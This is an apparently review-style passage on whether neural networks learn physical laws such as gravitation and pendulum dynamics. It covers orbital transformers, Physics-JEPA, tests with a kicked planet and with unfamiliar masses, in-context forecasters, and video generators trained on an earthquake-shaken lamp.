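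### Building in more of the physics

Liu and colleagues present their three changes as minimal assumptions that contain little physics, but other researchers have built in much more. The clearest success is still the graph network of Lemos and colleagues, which in 2022 recovered the law of gravitation from the motion of the solar system. They built in Newton's second and third laws and supplied the accelerations, calculated from changes in velocity every 30 minutes, so the network did not have to learn that acceleration was the relevant quantity. They also used logarithms of distance, and rotated the system at random during training so that the network could not rely on a preferred direction.

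They measured each error relative to the size of the true acceleration, so weak pulls counted as much as strong ones. This keeps a few very strong forces from dominating the training, a problem that may have spoiled the force-magnitude test of Vafa and colleagues. Like Liu and colleagues, they added noise to the training inputs to make long forecasts more stable.

The network was nevertheless a mediocre simulator. Its mean squared relative error was about 0.2%, so its accelerations were typically off by 4% or 5%, and its forecasts drifted from the true orbits after several months. Its learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Symbolic regression then found Newton's formula in these imperfect predictions. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6%, and the forecasts were as good as those from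 Newtonian gravity with the true masses.

This is the reverse of the orbital transformer, which forecasts very well but gave nonsensical formulas. Lemos and colleagues designed one part of their network to represent a force, so they knew where to look and the output had the right form. They say the discovery was possible only because of such built-in assumptions. Their result shows that gradient descent can find the inverse-square law when given Newton's framework, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find the framework itself.

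Christou and colleagues tested several levels of built-in physics. One of their models, Physics-JEPA, forecasts the motion of pendulums and springs from two images. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts features of the next image instead of its pixels. The baseline generates a whole sequence of features and converts them into angles and velocities. Physics-JEPA converts only the first images into an angle and a velocity, then passes them to a separate component. This component learns an energy function, derives the acceleration from the function's slope and steps the motion forward with a standard numerical method.

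Over 400 steps (20 seconds), the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians (about 50° to 13°). For a damped pendulum, it fell from 1.13 to 0.04 radians. But the added component had learned from the simulator's accelerations and energies, which the baseline never received.

To measure how much the energy function itself contributed, Christou and colleagues trained a matched control component with the same labels and stepping method, but it output the acceleration directly, without an energy function. Averaged over five training runs, its angle error was 0.248 radians, compared with 0.215 with the energy function. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore probably came from the labels and from building in the relation between position, velocity and acceleration. The energy function mainly improved conservation, reducing energy drift by a factor of about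 39.

The experiment also shows little about what the image network learned, because its feature predictions were identical with and without the mechanical component. Physics-JEPA forecasts better because the mechanical component generates the motion.

For planets, Christou and colleagues kept next-token prediction and also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum at each step. The network doesn't use this output when it forecasts, so any benefit must come from changes to the network itself. The average squared position error over 128 steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU².

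That sevenfold improvement comes mostly from one bad run. The three ordinary networks had a mean error of 1.08 AU² and a standard deviation of 1.64, which is possible only if one had an error of about 3 and the other two averaged about 0.13. Supervision on angular momentum reduced the error in all three matched pairs, and in all five of a larger set. But in a comparison with a control task that used a non-conserved radial quantity, it had the lower error in only three of five pairs. The result was also three of five when both networks received velocities and masses as inputs. Angular momentum may help mainly by making training more reliable, or by supplying information about velocity and mass.

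Christou and colleagues also tried a change more closely related to the form of the law. They added a small module that uses the last two moments to compute how far apart the bodies are and how they are moving relative to each other, and then estimates the next displacement. If the system is rotated, this estimate rotates with it, as gravity does. In networks that already predicted positions relative to the star, the module reduced the squared error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU². It also beat a general-purpose module of almost the same size in four of five paired comparisons, so the improvement didn't come only from the extra weights.

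This comes close to combining a short memory with tokens, although the rest of the network still sees the full history. Angular momentum drifted more with the module than without it, so the forecasts were not physically better in every respect. The data are also a weak test of gravity, because the heaviest star has about a hundredth of the Sun's mass. In the sequences with weekly observations, a typical planet would deviate from a straight line by only about a third of a bin over the whole forecast.

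Christou and colleagues also repeated a version of the force test, fine-tuning each network on 25 labelled moments per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. The best of nine versions used positions relative to the star and a training task that involved predicting how its own activations for each body would change. It averaged 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57°, so its predicted forces still pointed well away from the star. That score comes from only one pretraining run.

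In *JEPA-Anything*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied one general design to data from cells, weather, robots and orbits. The network splits its prediction into several parts and keeps them from duplicating one another. For the orbits, they trained it on simulated positions and velocities, extracted frequencies from its activations, and plotted them against the semi-major axes on logarithmic scales. Under Kepler's third law, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of −1.5. They found a slope of −1.4991, with an R² of 0.99999999.

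The agreement may have little to do with what the network learned. An orbit repeats exactly after each period, so anything computed from the planet's current position and velocity by a fixed rule repeats with it. The planet's x coordinate alone would give the same frequencies and hence the same slope, as would the activations of most untrained networks. If Cui and colleagues instead took the frequencies from the network's forecasts, the slope shows that the network predicts the periods accurately, which a Keplerian predictor also does.

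The velocities make the task easier still, because with GM fixed at 1, as Cui and colleagues' formula implies, a planet's position and velocity at a single moment determine its semi-major axis and therefore its period. They analysed one run and gave no baseline for the orbits, though they caution that separate factors don't by themselves establish causal mechanisms. Running the same frequency analysis on the raw coordinates and on an untrained network would show whether training contributed anything to the slope.

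## Tests under forces and conditions absent from training

Being able to read the force from inside a network is weak evidence of what the network would predict if someone disturbed the planet. Liu and colleagues expect their two kinds of network to differ most in that situation. They suggest that a Keplerian network is limited to familiar trajectories, while a Newtonian one could forecast something strictly outside its training data, which they call a "pink elephant". They offer this as speculation and their experiments don't test it, though the simplest test would be to give a planet a sudden push.

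### A planet with a 10% kick

Take a planet on a circular orbit, in units where GM, the radius and the speed are all 1, and raise its speed to 1.1 without changing its direction. Newton's mechanics gives the new semi-major axis a through

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM = 2 − 1.21 = 0.79

so a is 1.266. The planet is now at its closest approach, the eccentricity is 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and the farthest point of the new orbit is at a distance of 1.53. By Kepler's third law the period grows by a factor of 1.266^1.5, or 1.42.

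A predictor that fits one ellipse to the whole history keeps forecasting a path close to the old circle. Its error is 0.01 after 0.1 time units and 0.10 after 1. By the time the planet would have completed its old orbit, the error is 2.16, more than that orbit's diameter.

A Newtonian predictor given only positions also gets the first step after the kick wrong, because the kick doesn't show up in the data until the planet has moved. If the kick happens at the moment of an observation, the next position is enough to calculate the new velocity, and the later forecasts are right.

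A good score would separate a model's response to the kick from its ordinary errors. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) uses such a score for models that predict the effects of actions. The score compares the predicted change in the trajectory with the true change. A model scores 0 if it predicts the change exactly and 1 if it ignores the disturbance, as a predictor that continues the old circle would.

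The grid of Vafa and colleagues ends 50 AU from the centre, and this kick takes a planet to 1.53 times its original distance. A planet that starts on a circular orbit beyond about 33 AU would therefore reach positions for which the network has no token. The kick must also be large enough to show after positions are rounded to the nearest bin. At 10 AU from a star like the Sun, it shifts the next position by about a quarter of a bin if positions are recorded weekly, but by seven bins if they are recorded every six months.

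Positions from before the kick are a harder problem. The long-memory network of Liu and colleagues takes 100 positions as input, spaced 0.2 time units apart. If the window is full when the kick comes, positions from the old circle outnumber the new ones for 10 time units, which is longer than one complete new orbit. A bad forecast during that time may come from the old positions rather than a wrong rule. To check, the experimenter can repeat the forecast with a history that starts at the kick. These transformers were also trained on short histories, because training scores a prediction at every point in the sequence, including the early ones.

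The opposite problem is that a curve-fitter may recover as fast as a Newtonian predictor, because it can refit the ellipse once it drops the old positions. A kick would therefore be a poor way to compare the two networks of Liu and colleagues. The network with a two-position memory would probably recover first even if it fitted ellipses, because it doesn't retain the old orbit. The new orbit's size and shape also lie well inside the range of the networks' training data, so only the history before the kick is unusual.

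Testing with a lasting extra force avoids the refitting problem, but a network trained without one can fail even if it has perfectly learned the law its training data follow. The two-position network's input isn't enough to determine a constant sideways push, so the network would misplace the planet at every step.

The form of the error is therefore more informative than its size. If the network forecasts the path that the star's gravity alone would produce from the planet's current position and velocity, it is applying the old law. If the forecast bends back towards the old ellipse, the network is reproducing a learned curve.

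### New masses, stretched orbits and extra planets

Direct tests on kicked planets or altered force laws are hard to find. Christou and colleagues ran the closest ones, giving their next-token networks unfamiliar planetary systems without further training. The table shows the average squared error, in AU², over 64 steps for two of the networks. Both predict positions relative to the star, and one also has the module that compares pairs of bodies.

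| Test systems | Relative positions | With the pairwise module |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Eccentricity 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Eccentricity 0.75 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Lower masses | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Higher masses | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Four planets | 104 | 50,222 |

The training data includes some stretched orbits, but they are rare. Under the simulator's distribution, about one training orbit in seven has an eccentricity above 0.45, and about one in eighty is above 0.75. The errors grow as the examples get scarcer, as expected from interpolation. However, a very stretched orbit is also harder for a Newtonian predictor, because the planet moves so fast near the star.

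The new masses on which the networks seem to do well are those of very light stars, whose gravity barely bends a planet's path. Even at the longer sampling interval, a planet 16 AU from a typical star of this kind departs from a straight line by only about half an AU over the 31-year forecast. Lighter stars bend the paths even less, so both networks do better on them than on the reference systems.

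A second set of tests includes systems with heavier stars, which Christou and colleagues label as extrapolation. The relative-position network has an error of 120 AU² on these systems and 119 AU² on new nominal systems in the same set of tests, so the stars' mass can't explain the large error.

The four-planet result has the least to do with gravity, although it looks like the most dramatic failure. Both networks do worse than a forecast that simply repeats each planet's last position, which has an error of 97 AU². But the simulated planets exert no force on one another, so each still follows an ordinary ellipse. The test instead changed the format of the sequence, in which five bodies now take turns instead of two. When Christou and colleagues ran the forecast separately for each planet and its star, adding planets did not change the existing forecasts. A real test with a third body would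 need planets heavy enough to disturb each other.

They also tested whether a fine-tuned network's force predictions carry over to a star of twice the mass. The average cosine between predicted and true directions fell from 0.34 to 0.27 for the ordinary network and from 0.54 to 0.41 for the best version. Doubling a star's mass doesn't change the direction of its pull, so a network whose predicted forces pointed at the star would have scored equally well in both cases. But even the original star, at one solar mass, was about a hundred times heavier than any in pretraining, so both cases were far outside the pretraining range.

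### When a new value is new enough

Some researchers would not count the eccentricity results as tests of a law. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* that changing a parameter is informative only when the new value lies outside the training range, because a model can interpolate within that range.

Outside it, the data alone don't determine the answer. Infinitely many functions agree for every star between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, the range of Vafa and colleagues, and disagree at 10. To extrapolate, a learner needs an assumption about how the mass enters the law. Wang and colleagues supply one by making the parameter a multiplier:

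rate of change = parameter × (first learned function of the state) + (second learned function of the state)

Some small models, which are not transformers, transferred to unseen values of quantities such as gravity in a simulated fluid. Their designers had supplied a rule for these parameters, so a new value reused functions that the model had already learned. When the designers supplied no rule for a parameter, errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions. Comparison models that received the missing rule succeeded, so the failures came from a missing assumption, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

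Testing a network on a star whose mass is outside the training range may not show whether it has learned the law of gravity. By Kepler's third law, a planet orbiting a star of 10 solar masses has the same period as one at half the distance from a star of 1.25 solar masses, and the two orbits can have the same shape. A network that can enlarge familiar curves could therefore predict the first orbit from the second without computing a force. Conversely, a tokenised network might apply the right rule at familiar distances but be unable to rescale it, because it has to learn the spacing of its bins.

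### Forecasting a system by copying or counting

Two studies of time-series forecasters show why a network's success on a system it has never seen is weaker evidence that it has learned a general law than it seems.

The first is Zhang and Gilpin's work on forecasting by copying from earlier in the record. They find that the error of a copied forecast falls as L^(−1/d), where L is the record's length and d is the dimension of the set of states the motion visits. A closed orbit is a line, so d is 1 and doubling the record halves the error. If the motion fills a surface, d is 2 and halving the error takes a record four times as long.

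Pretrained forecasters do more than copy. Chronos often copies, but it beat the copying method when the record was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend. They recommend testing forecasters on tasks that copying can't do, such as inferring a hidden parameter or predicting a regime absent from the record.

A planet kicked out of a circular orbit would provide such a test. At the farthest point of its new orbit, the planet is 1.53 from the center of the old circle, whose radius is 1. If the record contains only positions from before the kick, the nearest one is 0.53 away, so a forecast that copied it would jump back by about half the old radius. A forecast made by fitting an ellipse would not depend on the nearest match in this way.

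In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, by next-token prediction on a single coordinate of one simulated system. Each transformer then had to forecast a different system with no further training. Over 100 pairs of systems, the forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the mean. The training data contained nothing about the second system's law, so the transformer had to get that system's dynamics from the context.

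The network appears to first use several successive values of the one visible coordinate as a substitute for the full state. Floris Takens proved that enough delayed values recover the geometry of the hidden motion. The number of past values that best described the network's behaviour rose with the dimension of the unseen system, although the input did not directly indicate that dimension.

Second, the network estimates how often each recent pattern leads to each next value. Bao and colleagues compared the network's table of transitions with one computed from the complete system. Both tables showed similar main timescales and similar regions where the motion lingers. As the context grew longer, the network's error fell at about the rate expected from counting these patterns.

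They reasonably distinguish this strategy from copying, since it combines many earlier occurrences instead of repeating one. But it still summarizes motion already in the context, so after a kick, the counts would describe the old orbit until enough new positions had accumulated. The transfer was also far from universal, because errors grew with the statistical difference between the training system and the new one.

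Nobody has established whether the orbital transformer works in this way. But the result shows that a next-token transformer can forecast an unfamiliar system without having learned its law in advance. A test of whether a transformer has learned a law should therefore require it to predict behavior unlike any in its context.

### Six video models and a shaken lamp

Researchers have tested video generators on physics more often than they have tested transformers trained on orbits. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) examined video generators on simple two-dimensional mechanics. According to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026), the models predicted accurately within the training distribution but extrapolated poorly beyond it. When they failed, they seemed to imitate the nearest training examples. The survey *World Models*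 (2026) reports that generated objects still often pass through one another and that gravity still behaves inconsistently.

Li, Wang and colleagues got a much better result on a narrower problem in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026). They adapted six pretrained models that generate video from an image (Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA), training each on 5,206 rendered videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes as it would in a recorded earthquake. Training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only small added components. The models were trained to match the videos, with no physical equation in the loss.

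Each model receives the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling and numbers for its motion. It generates two seconds at a time, continuing from the last two seconds of its own output. The true motion follows

d²θ/dt² + 2ζω dθ/dt + ω² sin θ = −(d²u/dt²) cos θ / L

where θ is the lamp's angle, u the ceiling's position, L the effective length, ω the natural frequency and ζ the damping. Li and colleagues divide this law into three tiers. Each adds a finer effect, with a weaker trace in the training videos.

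| Tier | Effect | Size in training, relative to the swing's squared displacement | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp swings most when the shaking is near its natural frequency | the swing itself | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | The rigid rod keeps the lamp on an arc, so it rises as it swings out | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Wide swings take longer, by 7.1% at 60° compared with 10° | 0.74% | 5 of 6, given two seconds of history |

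For the third tier, Li and colleagues stopped the shaking and released the lamp from a wide angle. They first showed the model two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same pose. The lamps in training have natural periods of about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds, so this history covers roughly one full swing, and a model could copy its timing. To test for copying, they substituted a history in which the period didn't lengthen with the width of the swing. Copying would have removed the lengthening from the models' predictions, but the share of the true lengthening that they reproduced fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

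Five models had median lengthenings of the period between 0.60 and 1.32 times the true value. The pass mark was fairly generous, since a model's period only had to be closer to the true period than to a constant one. SANA passed at 45° but not at 60°, and it had also failed the second tier.

Li and colleagues changed the shaking halfway through a video, which is the closest this study comes to kicking a planet. They halved, replaced or stopped the shaking, producing 63 altered cases with the same history as the originals. Wan followed 60 of them accurately, SANA followed 27, and the other four models followed between 53 and 63. This is good evidence that the generated motion depends on the force. However, the training videos contained a great variety of shaking, whereas the orbital transformers were never given an external force.

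The models also extrapolated to rods of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. In videos from Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, the lamps' periods were always shorter than any in training for the 0.70-metre rod and longer for the 1.76-metre rod. Wan's median error in the implied length was at most 6.3%. Copying the nearest training example, the failure reported in 2024, would have given an error of 14 to 17%.

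Pretraining seems to matter for some of these results but not for learning the law. Li and colleagues trained two further models on the same lamp videos without a pretrained generator. On ordinary cases their errors were about half of Wan's, and with two seconds of history both reproduced the longer period of wide swings. Their periods for the new rods fell outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 fits, compared with all 36 for Wan. Given only one frame of a lamp released at a wide angle, neither model kept the lamp's shape. Both merged three lamps into one.

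The last two failures concern drawing at least as much as mechanics, because a model that can't draw a tilted lamp can't show how it swings. The comparison is also limited because, although Li and colleagues know what was in the 5,206 videos, the pretrained models had already been trained on vast amounts of other video, probably including pendulums.

### Why a learned law may not show

When Hunyuan starts from a single frame with the lamp at 60°, the lamp hangs there motionless. Given two seconds of history, the same model makes the lamp swing and lengthens its period correctly. A pendulum's motion depends on its starting position and velocity, but a still image shows only the position, so the model has to infer that the lamp is at rest in a pose it has hardly seen. Only Wan reproduced the third tier from a single frame, in three of four sampling runs.

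The model can also lose the state later. Each new window receives only the frames just generated, so small errors in position and timing carry over from one window to the next. When Li and colleagues replaced the generated history with true frames, the horizontal error after the first two seconds fell by 61 to 76%. When Wan advanced in shorter steps, the damping of the swing roughly doubled, much as changing the time step changes the damping in some numerical methods.

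The pendulum experiments of Christou and colleagues also show that a larger error under changed gravity does not necessarily mean a model has failed to learn how gravity works. Their mechanical component had an average angle error of 0.22 radians under ordinary conditions and 0.91 when gravity was 1.5 times as strong. Changing the colour of the pendulum's bob raised the error almost as much, to 0.90, although colour has no effect on a pendulum's motion. The learned equation was the same in both tests. In the colour test, the network misread the angle and velocity from the images. In the gravity test, it had no way to detect the change, because its input was only two frames and did not include the new value.

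Some failures do seem to lie in the learned dynamics. Li and colleagues also trained one version of Wan on a double pendulum and on a block that rocks and hits the floor. The model reproduced the double pendulum's two natural frequencies and the block's slower rocking at larger amplitudes. But the block should lose speed at each impact, and in the model's output it lost only 31% of the correct amount. Giving the model true frames as history didn't fix this. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are too brief to provide a strong training signal.

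The video models differ from the orbital transformer in ways that matter to the dispute. They generate the frames of a window together by removing noise from a continuous, compressed form of the video, instead of predicting the next token. They use at most two seconds of the past and receive the driving force as an input. In these respects they are closer to the continuous, short-memory networks of Liu and colleagues. Their success shows that a network can reproduce a nonlinear law without a physical equation in its loss, but it doesn't show what next-token training on undisturbed orbits produces.

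Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the predicted motion obeys it on unseen cases, however the model represents it internally. A network could pass this test by storing a table of periods for different swing widths and interpolating between them. About 1% of the training windows contained swings beyond 45°, so the wide releases may have been rare in training rather than absent from it.
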